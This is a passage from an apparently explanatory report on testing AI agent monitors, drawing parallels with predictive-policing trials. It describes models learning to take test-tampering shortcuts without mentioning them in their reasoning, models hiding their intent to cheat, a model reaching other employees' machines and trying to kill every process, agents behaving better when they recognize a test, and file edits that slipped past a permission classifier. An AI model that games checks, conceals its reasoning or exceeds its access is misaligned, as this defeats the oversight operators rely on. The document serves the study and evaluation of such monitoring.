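The trial is good evidence that the software did not skew arrests more than the analysts did. It is much weaker evidence that there was no feedback loop, because analysts also study past crime records and may have sent officers to the same neighborhoods for the same reason, so both groups' arrests could have been equally skewed. To detect a loop, researchers would have to compare forecasts over time with a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols. The Markup (2021) noted that another 2018 study, led by one of PredPol's founders, estimated that under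 the software, Latino residents of Indianapolis would be patrolled two to four times as much as white residents.

### Review budgets that follow past findings

An operator can create the same loop by assigning reviewers to the kinds of work where they have found the most misbehavior. Suppose agents do 10,000 email runs and 10,000 database runs a week and misbehave in 2% of each. Reviewers can read 1,000 runs a week, picked at random within each kind, and they make no mistakes. The records start with 12 cases of misbehavior from email and 8 from database work, only because an earlier team spent more time reviewing email.

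The table compares two ways of dividing the reviews. One divides them in proportion to each kind's past findings, as in the urn. The other gives 80% of the reviews to whichever kind has more findings so far. The figures are averages, with email listed first.

| Week | Reviews, proportional | Total findings | Reviews, 80% to the leader | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 12 / 8 | – | 12 / 8 |
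| 1 | 600 / 400 | 24 / 16 | 800 / 200 | 28 / 12 |
| 2 | 600 / 400 | 36 / 24 | 800 / 200 | 44 / 16 |
| 3 | 600 / 400 | 48 / 32 | 800 / 200 | 60 / 20 |
| 4 | 600 / 400 | 60 / 40 | 800 / 200 | 76 / 24 |

Under the proportional rule, the accidental 60–40 split never goes away, and the evidence for it seems to grow. After nine weeks the totals would be 120 and 80, a gap too large to dismiss as chance. The gap comes from the uneven number of reviews, not from a difference between the agents.

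The other rule is worse because it can hide a real difference in misbehavior rates. Email reviews add 16 findings a week, so the 200 database reviews would need to produce more than 16 to catch up, which requires a misbehavior rate above 8%. Database agents could be almost four times as likely to misbehave as email agents and still get a quarter as many reviews.

The operator can escape this loop by dividing the number of findings by the number of reviews. In the last two columns, four weeks of reviews produced 64 findings from 3,200 email runs and 16 from 800 database runs, a rate of 2% for both. Police could similarly divide discoveries by patrol hours, but they would need an accurate count of those hours, and the figures from tracking systems in Los Angeles differed by thousands. By contrast, an operator's software can record exactly which runs someone reviewed.

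Complaints from users and colleagues can serve the same purpose as resident reports, since people may notice a deleted file whether or not a reviewer was looking. But they will notice some kinds of misbehavior far more often than others. Few customers would learn that an agent had sent their phone numbers to the wrong contractor.

Dividing by the number of reviews works here only because the reviewers picked runs at random within each kind. Most monitoring systems send reviewers the runs that the monitor flagged, which are not a random sample.

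### When reviews retrain the monitor

Labels from past reviews are a natural source of training data for the next version of a monitor, especially when real examples of misbehavior are scarce. But if reviewers read only flagged runs, the labels leave out any misbehavior in runs the monitor failed to flag.

In a hypothetical example, an agent attaches a file to a message in 200 runs and pastes text into a message in another 200. In each group, 50 runs leak private data. The first monitor flags 80% of the attachment runs and 20% of the pasted-text runs, and within each group it is no more likely to flag a leak than a harmless run. Reviewers label every flagged run correctly, and the training software treats all unflagged runs as harmless. The next monitor learns each group's leak rate from these labels and flags every run in any group whose rate is above 10%.

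| | Attached files | Pasted text |
|---|---|---|
| True leak rate | 25% | 25% |
| Runs flagged by the first monitor | 160 | 40 |
| Leaks found | 40 | 10 |
| Leak rate the next monitor learns | 20% | 5% |
| Runs flagged by the next monitor | 200 | 0 |
| Leaks found | 50 | 0 |

After one round of retraining, the monitor misses every leak in pasted text. Its recall, calculated from its own records, is 100% because the 50 leaks it missed are all labeled "harmless". A third version trained on those records would learn to classify pasting text as harmless.

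An operator can treat unreviewed runs as unknown and leave them out of the training data. In this example, that would have given the correct leak rate of 25% in the first round, since 10 of the 40 reviewed pasted-text runs leaked data. But a useful monitor flags the runs that look most suspicious, so the leak rate among flagged runs will normally be higher than in the group as a whole. And once a monitor stops flagging a group altogether, reviewers produce no new labels that could correct it. SafetyDrift's flags seem to depend on the task category, so an operator who retrained it only on reviewed flags would learn almost nothing about misbehavior in debugging work.

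Reviewers can add their own errors by trusting the monitor. Suppose 80 of 1,000 flagged runs are harmful, and reviewers recognize all 80 but also confirm 10% of the 920 false flags. The training data then contains 80 correct "harmful" labels and 92 wrong ones, so the next monitor would learn from more false alarms than real cases of misbehavior.

If a flag halts the run, there may be no harm for a reviewer to find, even when the forecast was right. The next section covers this problem.

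### Auditing a random share of unflagged runs

To correct for the monitor's choices, an operator has to review some runs that the monitor did not choose. These audits can be rare, as long as every run has some chance of review and the operator knows that chance. The operator then weights each reviewed run by one divided by its chance of review. If reviewers read one run in 100 from a group, each finding from that group counts as 100 findings, because it also stands for about 99 similar runs that nobody read. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and the correction by Ensign and colleagues is a version of it.

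Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 runs in a month, and reviewers read every flagged run, 10% of the runs that scored just below the threshold, and 1% of the rest.

| Group | Runs | Reviewed | Harmful runs found | Weight | Estimated harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Just below the threshold | 8,000 | 800 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| Low score | 90,000 | 900 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
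| Total | 100,000 | 3,700 | 313 | | 520 |

Without the weights, the monitor seems to have caught 300 of 313 harmful runs, a recall of 96%. Applying the weights lowers the estimated recall to 58%, or 300 of 520. The estimated prevalence of harmful runs is 0.52%.

The estimate is uncertain mainly because the audit found only one harmful run in the low-score group. The true number there could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 560, which alone leaves recall between 31% and 71%. Even this rough estimate rules out the 96% figure. Reading more of those runs would narrow the range, but at ten minutes each, every further 1% of the group would take 150 hours. An operator may have to combine several months of audits to get a useful estimate.

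Mistakes by reviewers are a more serious problem than the small sample. If reviewers wrongly called 1% of the 900 low-score runs harmful, they would report about nine false findings, and the weights would scale those up to 900 harmful runs that don't exist. The operator should have a second person check every finding from the audits, which takes little time because there are only a handful. Reviewers also shouldn't know which runs the monitor flagged, since they may look harder for trouble where they expect it. Putting audited and flagged runs in the same queue would help hide this.

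The same weights correct the training data. In the leak example, the first monitor left 160 pasted-text runs unflagged, and 40 of them leaked data. A 10% audit would cover 16 of these runs and find about 4 leaks, each with a weight of 10. Adding the 10 leaks from the flagged runs gives 50 leaks in 200 runs, so the next monitor would learn the correct rate of 25%. A single audit of 16 runs could easily find two leaks or six, but the errors would no longer all be in the same direction.

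Random sampling suits the monitoring of agents better than it suits policing. Police who searched people at random would intrude on many they had no reason to search. A reviewer can read the log of a finished run without delaying the agent, although the log may contain private data that needs protection. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways it checks its monitoring system.

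An operator that halts flagged runs can also audit its halts by letting a small random share of low-risk flagged runs continue under close watch.

### When a flag becomes a penalty

The feedback loops described so far distort what people and monitors learn about agents. AI developers can create another loop by letting a monitor's verdicts affect the agent's training. In policing, offenders may similarly learn to avoid places where they expect a patrol, but the parallel is loose because training changes the agent directly and does so thousands of times.

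In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A developer who wants less misbehavior might subtract points whenever a monitor raises a flag. The agent can then avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point when its work passes a task's tests. Honest work passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut such as tampering with the tests always passes. A monitor reads the agent's written reasoning and subtracts 1 point for each flag. It flags 90% of the shortcuts the agent describes there and 10% of those the agent doesn't mention.

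| Behavior | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, described in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The penalty makes an openly described shortcut a worse choice than honest work, as the developer intended, but an unmentioned shortcut is now the best choice. The agent can learn to take it without planning any deception. If some attempts happen to take the shortcut without mentioning it in their reasoning, those attempts score higher and training reinforces them.

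Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes signs of this in one of the company's own training runs, a small one that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

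The penalty would have looked very effective to anyone who read only the reasoning. Assuming the signs in the solutions tracked the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80, so most of the 61% drop came from a change in what the model wrote rather than what it did. A monitor that depended on such mentions could have caught at most 89% of shortcuts at the start of training and 64% at the end.

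Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the other run. Two small training runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model, but *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

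OpenAI found in 2025 that its models often stated openly that they meant to cheat on a task, and that a second model could catch this by reading their reasoning. Penalizing such statements reduced cheating when the training pressure was light, but under strong pressure models could learn to hide their intent and keep cheating. OpenAI's policy is therefore not to grade written reasoning directly during reinforcement learning.

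The policy has been hard to follow. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could read those models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In an outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the accident. Together with Google's result, this suggests that the damage depends on how strong the penalty is and how long it is applied, and that a single accident need not ruin a monitor.

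Flags can still affect training when the reasoning is left out of the score. For example, a developer might discard flagged runs and train on the rest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain misbehavior and the monitor flags 80 of them, with no false flags. Discarding those 80 lowers the share of runs with misbehavior from 10% to 2.2%, but the monitor missed all 20 of the bad runs that remain. A model trained on the remaining 920 runs may misbehave less often but be harder to catch when it does. An operator who halts flagged runs and later trains a model on completed work applies the same filter, perhaps without intending to.

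Halts during reinforcement learning are riskier still. A run that ends early normally earns no points, so a preemptive halt acts as a penalty even if unintended. The agent would then learn to avoid whatever raises the forecast. If the forecast depends on reading customer records that the task requires, the agent may learn to skip them and do the task badly. It may also learn not to state its plans if the monitor uses them to make the forecast.

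A developer can reduce these risks by recording flags during training without letting them change the score or end the run, except where the agent could do real damage outside the training environment. When reviewers confirm a flag, engineers can fix the task that rewarded the misbehavior, for example by moving the tests where the agent can't edit them. In the scoring example, this fix would cut the reward for tampering from 1 point to 0, whether or not the agent mentioned it. The developer should also keep at least one monitor separate from training, including from decisions about which runs to keep. If the training monitor raises fewer flags while the separate monitor finds as much misbehavior as before, the agent has probably learned to avoid the flags.

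## Testing a monitor whose halts remove the outcome

When an operator halts the customer-feedback agent at the database search, nobody learns whether the agent would have emailed the raw records or deleted the phone numbers first, so the log can't be used to tell a correct halt from a false alarm.

### What an operator can still count

Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 runs and the operator halts all 200 that it flags. Reviewers later find 20 violations in the 9,800 runs that continued. Anywhere from none to all of the 200 halted runs might have ended in a violation, so the share of flags that were false alarms could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the share of violations the monitor missed could be anywhere from about 9% to 100%.

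| | If none of the 200 would have gone wrong | If all 200 would have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0% | 100% |
| Recall | 0% | 91% |
| False positive rate | 2.0% | 0% |

Assuming what a halted run would have done distorts the monitor's measured accuracy. Counting every halt as a prevented violation gives a perfect record to a monitor that halts every run. If the operator instead counts every halted run as harmless because it contains no violation, a perfect monitor gets a precision of zero, and engineers who retrain it on those records will train it to treat correct flags as mistakes. A drop in violations after the halts begin doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate either. Zhao and colleagues' reversed forecasts also raised an agent's safety score, because the agent got so little done.

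Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using the fact that some judges release more people than others. Defendants released by a lenient judge give some indication of how similar defendants jailed by a strict judge would have behaved. An operator could compare two teams with different halting thresholds in the same way, if both teams' agents do the same kind of work.

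Pausing runs for human review creates a less obvious version of the problem. Outcomes are known only for the flagged runs that the reviewer lets continue, and those are the ones that looked harmless to the reviewer. They probably go wrong less often than the stopped runs would have, so judging the monitor by them makes it look less precise than it is.

A related idea, *performative prediction*, covers forecasts that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the machine-learning version to Perdomo and colleagues (2020). Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which leads the visitor to click on it. Others are self-negating, as when a traffic service predicts an empty road and drivers fill it. A forecast that triggers a halt is self-negating by design, like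 a medical prediction made in time to prevent the illness, an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026).

In the 1950s, economists proved that at least one published forecast can still come true after people react to it, if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. A halting threshold breaks that condition because the outcome jumps at the threshold. Suppose a run has a 60% chance of a violation if it continues, and the operator halts any run with a forecast of 50% or more. A forecast at or above 50% stops the run and makes the true chance zero, while a lower forecast lets the run continue and leaves the true chance at 60%. No forecast can match the true chance, so the forecast has to mean the chance of a violation *if nobody intervenes*, and a test has to measure what happens in that case.

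### Whether an early flag is a success or a mistake

Researchers who test monitors on recorded runs avoid this problem because the recordings show how each run ended. They still disagree about how to score a flag that comes before the violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori count it as a success. Most of SafetyDrift's correct flags came two to seven steps before the violation, most often four, and the two researchers describe this as a reliable window for intervention.

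Felicia and colleagues treat such a flag as a false alarm in StepShield, their benchmark of coding agents that go rogue. Their *Early Intervention Rate* (EIR) uses *r* for the first rogue step and *d* for the step at which the detector first flags the run:

EIR = (detected rogue runs with *r* ≤ *d* ≤ *r* + 3) / (all detected rogue runs)

If an agent hides a password in a code commit at step 9, a flag at any step from 9 to 12 counts as timely, but a flag at step 8 does not. The paper also reports the average gap, *d* − *r*, which is negative when flags come early. The results below are for 108 rogue runs and 108 clean runs of the same tasks.

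| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | EIR | Average gap (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| 23 types of behavioral rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 |
| Patterns first, language model for unclear cases | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |
| Language model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |

A detector that flagged every run at a random step would have an EIR of 0.24. The text patterns caught 86% of the rogue runs, but their EIR was no higher than that. Multiplying EIR by recall gives the share of all rogue runs that a detector flagged on time, which was about 20% for the patterns and 85% for the judge.

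SafetyDrift would look similar to the text patterns by this measure. Its average gap is −3.7 steps, and nearly all its correct flags would get no credit.

A good argument for StepShield's rule is that without it, a detector could get an excellent lead time by flagging every run at the first step. The text patterns come close to this. They flagged roughly two-thirds of the rogue runs before anything had gone wrong, but they also flagged 78% of the clean runs at some point, so their early flags were probably not forecasts. SafetyDrift's scoring has no protection against indiscriminate flagging. In its communication tasks, every run ended in a labeled violation, so any flag would count as a correct early warning.

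But the rule gives late flags too much credit. StepShield's detectors receive each action before it executes, so a flag at step 9 could still stop the commit. A flag at step 12 gets the same credit, although the password was exposed three steps earlier. If the rogue step deletes a database, only a flag at or before that step is useful.

The way the benchmark was built also suits its scoring. Felicia and colleagues had language models write the runs in pairs, with the rogue version departing from the clean one at a chosen step. The earlier steps may contain nothing to forecast from, so an early flag on this data is nearly always luck. Real agents may give some warning, such as reading sensitive files they don't need.

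To choose between the two scorings, an operator needs to know whether runs with an early flag go wrong more often than comparable runs without one. The operator could test this by restarting the agent from many flagged points and from unflagged points at the same stage of the same tasks. If 60% of the restarts from flagged points and 20% of those from unflagged points ended in violations, the early flags should be credited as forecasts. If the figures were 60% and 58%, the monitor would have detected only that the tasks were risky.

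### Shadow mode

The simplest way to see how flagged runs end is to let them continue. In *shadow mode*, the monitor scores live runs and records its flags, but nobody acts on them. OpenAI's early monitor for its internal coding agents worked similarly, reviewing sessions after they ended, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026).

To test a monitor's forecasts, the operator has to give it the session one step at a time, because a monitor that reads a finished session isn't forecasting. The operator also has to keep the monitor's first flag, even if later steps suggest it was wrong. StepShield's tests follow both rules.

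Shadow mode lets the harm happen. In the earlier cost example, each leak that a halt would have prevented costs the operator $80,000. An operator who has no monitor yet already accepts that loss, so a trial in shadow mode adds no risk, but an operator with a working monitor would give up its protection.

For some kinds of harm, a check on the proposed action solves this problem. The forecast runs in shadow mode, while a second check blocks the email call if the agent makes it. The operator learns whether the agent attempted the leak without any data leaving the company. The second check can also make errors, and the method doesn't work for harm that builds up without any single forbidden action, such as leaving a stove on.

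Shadow mode also tests only the forecast. It can't show whether a halt would have helped or what the user would have done next.

### Replaying a run from a saved state

An operator can also halt the real run and continue a copy of it to see what might have happened. When the monitor flags the run, the software saves the agent's full context and files, loads them into a sandbox and lets the agent continue from that point many times.

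If 6 of 20 replays of a flagged run end in a leak, the estimated risk for that run is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 52%. To measure a monitor's precision, the operator needs only the average risk over many flagged runs, so replaying 500 flagged runs once each is far more informative than replaying one run 500 times.

OpenAI tested the safeguards it added for its long-running model by replaying a small set of internal cases in which the model had previously done something misaligned. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. In one miss, the model connected to other machines under its user's account and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. In another, it tried to kill every process it could on its machine and failed only because the command timed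 out.

The main caveat, given in a footnote, is that a replayed run might not repeat the original misaligned action, because the model's behavior is partly random and OpenAI could not reconstruct each environment perfectly. If the model behaves well the second time, the monitor has nothing to catch. Replaying the same cases without the safeguards would show how often the misbehavior recurs. If, for example, it recurred in 60% of unprotected replays and succeeded in 10% of protected ones, the safeguards could explain the difference. OpenAI published no such comparison and no counts. The test also could not show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work, because every case had gone wrong before.

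Replays can also mislead because models often recognize when they are being tested. An agent that notices that a mailbox is fake may behave better than it would have in the real one, and a correct flag will then look like a false alarm. OpenAI says that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use.

An operator can check whether the sandbox understates the risk by taking runs whose real endings are known and replaying them in the sandbox from the same points. If agents broke a rule in 4% of the real runs but only 1% of the replays, the replays are missing most of the risk. The operator would need several hundred such runs to see the difference clearly.

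### Withholding some halts at random

The operator can measure what a halt achieves by randomly halting some flagged runs and letting the others continue. Neither shadow mode nor replay measures this. Random halting is acceptable only where the possible harm is small or reversible, for example when an agent edits documents that have backups.

In this hypothetical trial, the monitor flags 1,000 low-stakes runs. The operator follows each task to its end, including any second attempt the user makes after a halt.

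| | Flagged tasks | Tasks in which an agent broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed to continue | 200 | 16 (8%) |
| Halted | 800 | 24 (3%) |

The first row gives the monitor's precision, 8%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 13%. The second row isn't zero because some users restarted the task and the new run broke the rule. Halting therefore reduced violations by 5 percentage points, or about 40 violations in 800 halts, with an interval from about 1 to 9 points. An operator who followed only the original runs would have missed the violations in the restarts and put the reduction at 8 points.

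The same trial can count unfinished tasks in both groups, which directly measures the work lost to a false halt. Its results apply only to the kinds of run in the trial. Agents with access to payments may respond differently, and an operator can't randomly let their flagged runs continue to find out.

### Three trials of police forecasts

Police departments have already run randomized trials of this kind. In 2012, police department staff in Shreveport, Louisiana, built a model to predict property crime in areas about the size of a city block. The trial grouped districts into pairs. One district in each pair, chosen at random, received maps of the predicted areas, and the other sent patrols to places with recent property crimes. Both had overtime money for these patrols, according to RAND, which evaluated the trial. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive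 Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) reports no statistical evidence that crime fell. But one city has few districts to compare, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Los Angeles had a better result. In a 2015 field trial in three of the city's police divisions, Mohler and colleagues compared patrols guided by an algorithm with patrols guided by crime analysts. The algorithm's patrols led to 7.4% less crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol than the analysts' did, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews evidence on crime programs. The difference was statistically significant. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* puts the reduction at 4.3 crimes a week at average patrol levels.

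Two of the authors founded PredPol and stood to gain from a good result. Random assignment limits how much that interest could affect the outcome, but it could still affect the choice of what to measure. The 7.4% depends on patrol minutes, which were not randomly assigned. Los Angeles officers went to the boxes when they had no radio calls to answer, so busy days may have had more crime and less patrol. That would make patrols look more effective than they were, though it should have affected the analysts' patrols too.

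The Philadelphia trial is the most useful for agent monitoring because it tested several responses to the same forecasts. The police used HunchLab, an outside company's software, and the researchers randomly divided 20 districts into four groups. In the first group, officers only heard about the predicted areas at roll call. The second group sent a marked car to those areas, and the third sent an unmarked car, often with officers in plain clothes. According to CrimeSolutions, neither car had to answer ordinary calls. The fourth group had no access to the forecasts.

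| City | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shreveport | Patrols of recent hot spots | No evidence of less property crime |
| Los Angeles | Patrols of areas chosen by analysts | 7.4% less crime per 1,000 patrol minutes |
| Philadelphia, marked cars | No forecasts | 31% less property crime than expected, not statistically reliable |
| Philadelphia, unmarked cars or briefings | No forecasts | No meaningful reduction |

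All three Philadelphia responses used forecasts from the same software, so differences in forecast accuracy probably don't explain why only the marked cars seemed to help. The response to an accurate forecast can still be useless, so forecasts and responses have to be tested separately. In Los Angeles, the software's boxes contained more crime than the analysts' choices, but that result alone could not show how much crime police patrols would prevent.

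The comparison group also matters. The Shreveport and Los Angeles trials tested what forecasts added, because they compared them with another way of choosing places. The Philadelphia trial compared forecasts plus a dedicated car with neither, and a marked car sent to last month's hot spots might have done just as well. An agent operator could separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of halting with three groups: one that halts on the monitor's forecast, one that halts equally often on a simple rule such as the task category, and one with no early halts. If the first two groups have the same results, the forecast works no better than the simple rule.

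Rare events also weakened the Philadelphia trial. The predicted areas were so small that few crimes happened in them under any policy, and the reduction from marked cars was probably too small to change crime totals across a district. If one agent run in 1,000 breaks a rule and a monitor would halve that rate, a trial needs about 47,000 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the operator randomizes only flagged runs, and 8% of those would break a rule, about 550 runs in each group are enough to detect a halving. This is a strong reason to randomly withhold halts after a flag rather than switch the monitor off for half of all agents.

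### How many cases a test needs

Even a test with no errors leaves some doubt. If a monitor's true false positive rate is *f*, its chance of passing *n* harmless runs without a false flag is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* for *f*, known as the *rule of three*. By the same rule, an operator needs about 125 replays without a violation to show that one run's risk is below 2.4%, the threshold for discarding a run in the cost example.

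The *n* in this rule has to count independent cases. Anthropic reports an outside test of auto mode in which none of 720 attacks succeeded. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the success rate. But the test had 72 attack scenarios, each repeated ten times. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the test is closer to 72 independent cases, and the limit is about 4%. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether guardrails respect what a user has authorized, rightly states that its 160 test inputs are not independent scenarios, since they are four versions each of 40 scenarios.

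SafetyDrift's results have this weakness too. The 95% interval for its recall, 83% to 99%, was calculated as if the 38 harmful test runs were independent. Nearly all of them must have come from the same 20 communication and data-handling tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

When a test does find errors, the *Wilson interval* gives a range for the true rate. With *p* for the observed rate and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

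(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Anthropic reports that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, or about 9. Putting 9/52 and *n* = 52 into the formula gives 0.196 ± 0.102, which is the earlier range of 9% to 30%.

The interval accounts only for chance error, and the way Anthropic built the test could have introduced a larger error. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterward, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first stage of the classifier and to decide what text it should read. A system usually does better on cases its designers used to adjust it. Both problems suggest the true miss rate is above 17%, although Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since then.

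In a later exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded and kept another set secret. The improved classifier caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. The overall drop in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, is less informative because it includes the attacks that Anthropic had seen.

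### How the choice of cases changes the result

An independent stress test of auto mode had a very different result. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorization (95% interval 74% to 87%). For the test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. The requests asked an agent to clean up code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete old build files. They varied in how exactly the user named the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was.

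Part of the reason is that auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project folder. When an agent lacked the usual command for a job, it often edited the relevant file instead, with the same effect. Such edits made up 37% of the 253 actions in the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the raw counts, which allow a breakdown when combined with the published rates.

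| | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Harmless actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reviewed the action | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edit that skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked 30% of the overreaching ones and 32% of the harmless ones, so a block on these requests did not indicate whether the user had authorized the action. The classifier seems to have reacted to how dangerous an action looked. It blocked 35% of harmless actions in high-risk settings but only 9% in low-risk ones, and it missed more overreach when the action affected a single object than when it affected many.

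Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of cases. They chose requests that were hard to interpret, and most real requests are probably clearer. But the classifier's misses on Anthropic's own cases also came mostly from misjudging what the user had agreed to. The stress test therefore focused on a weakness that will sometimes affect real users.

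| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or overreaching cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in permission prompts | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overreach by agents of Anthropic employees | 52 | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests | 142 | 81% |

The result for planted commands comes from a later version of auto mode than the other three rows, but the choice of cases probably explains most of the spread. No single figure in the table is the miss rate for every operator. An operator whose users write short, vague requests should expect a rate closer to the bottom of the table than an operator whose users name every file and branch.

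Small details of a test can matter just as much. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defenses for agents, needed Claude Code to propose particular tool calls so that it could record auto mode's verdict on them. When the instruction to propose them was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because the user appeared to have asked for it. That would have made the defense look useless, so *Ajar* put the instruction in the system prompt instead. The model still refused to issue some of the calls, and those cases are missing from auto mode's score, which is another case of selective labels. If the model tended to refuse the most dangerous calls, the test left out the ones where auto mode's verdict mattered most.

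### What a monitor's report should contain

A report on a forecasting monitor should give operators enough information to work out how it would perform on their own agents:

- what counts as a violation, including whether an attempt that another check blocked counts, and how reviewers identified the first bad step
- what the monitor could see when it raised each flag, and which of the agent's actions it never checks
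- the number of independent tasks as well as the number of runs, where they came from, and whether the designers used any of them to adjust the monitor
- recall and false positive rate for whole runs, with intervals, and the resulting precision at several levels of prevalence
- the full spread of lead times, together with how often the monitor flagged comparable harmless runs by the same step
- the score of a simple rule, such as flagging by task category, on the same runs
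- how the researchers learned what flagged runs would have done, with the number of runs they let continue or replayed, and how well replays matched real endings
- the effect of halts on both violations and finished tasks, from a randomized comparison that includes second attempts
- cases missing from the results, such as calls that the model refused to make, and any signs that the agent recognized the test
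- the versions of the agent and the monitor, and who paid for the test or sells the product

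## Which objections to pre-crime measures apply to AI agents

Even if a monitor passes every test in the previous section, an operator might be wrong to act on its forecasts. Critics of *pre-crime* measures, which target people for offenses they may commit later, raise objections that hold even when forecasts are accurate.

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, ran a program of this kind. It used a simple algorithm to list "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, whom it expected to commit crimes. Deputies visited these people and their families and looked for minor violations, such as long grass, missing house numbers or unvaccinated pets. In *Case Closed*, Wilson (2024), who writes for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that sued the sheriff, quotes a deputy's email: "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". One of the firm's clients, Robert Jones, said that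 deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year and arrested his son, a minor, 16 times (FOX 13 News, *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*). The sheriff's office said in 2022 that the program connected past offenders with help and had reduced crime (Reason, *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit*, 2024).

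### Punishment for an act not committed

Ari Bargil, a lawyer for the Pasco families, objected to "punishing people we think might be criminals in the future". His objection has three premises: the person has not committed the act, the measure is a punishment, and the police apply it to the person whose conduct they are forecasting.

The first premise holds for agents, since a forecast flag by definition comes before the violation. The second fails, at least for a pause, which is not punishment because it expresses no blame. Nobody has shown that an agent loses anything it cares about while it is paused with its state saved. If AI systems turn out to have interests, a pause that the operator can lift would still burden them only lightly.

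The third premise also fails, but this makes matters worse for the user, who is harmed by the halt even though the forecast is not about them. Something similar happened in Pasco County, where a deputy in a video Wilson describes tells a woman that she is getting citations because her son is on the list. A user whose summary arrives late suffers far less than she did, and the operator can compensate by refunding or repeating the run. The operator should at least count the user's loss when setting the threshold. If a run is worth $2,000 to its user but the operator counts only $20 of staff time as the cost of discarding it, the operator would stop runs at a risk of 0.025% instead of 2.4%.

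The objection applies in full again if the operator uses a flag against the user, for example by suspending the account or reporting the user to an employer. A forecast that an agent will leak data is poor evidence of what its user wants, especially if an attacker has hijacked the agent. The operator should act only against the run unless a reviewer finds that the user asked for the harm.

### Judging by conduct or by group

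Another objection is that police should judge people by what they do, not by the groups they belong to. Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this principle law by banning AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a criminal offense "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Under the Act's Recital 42, people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour", and traits such as nationality, place of residence, debt or type of car are not enough to judge them on.

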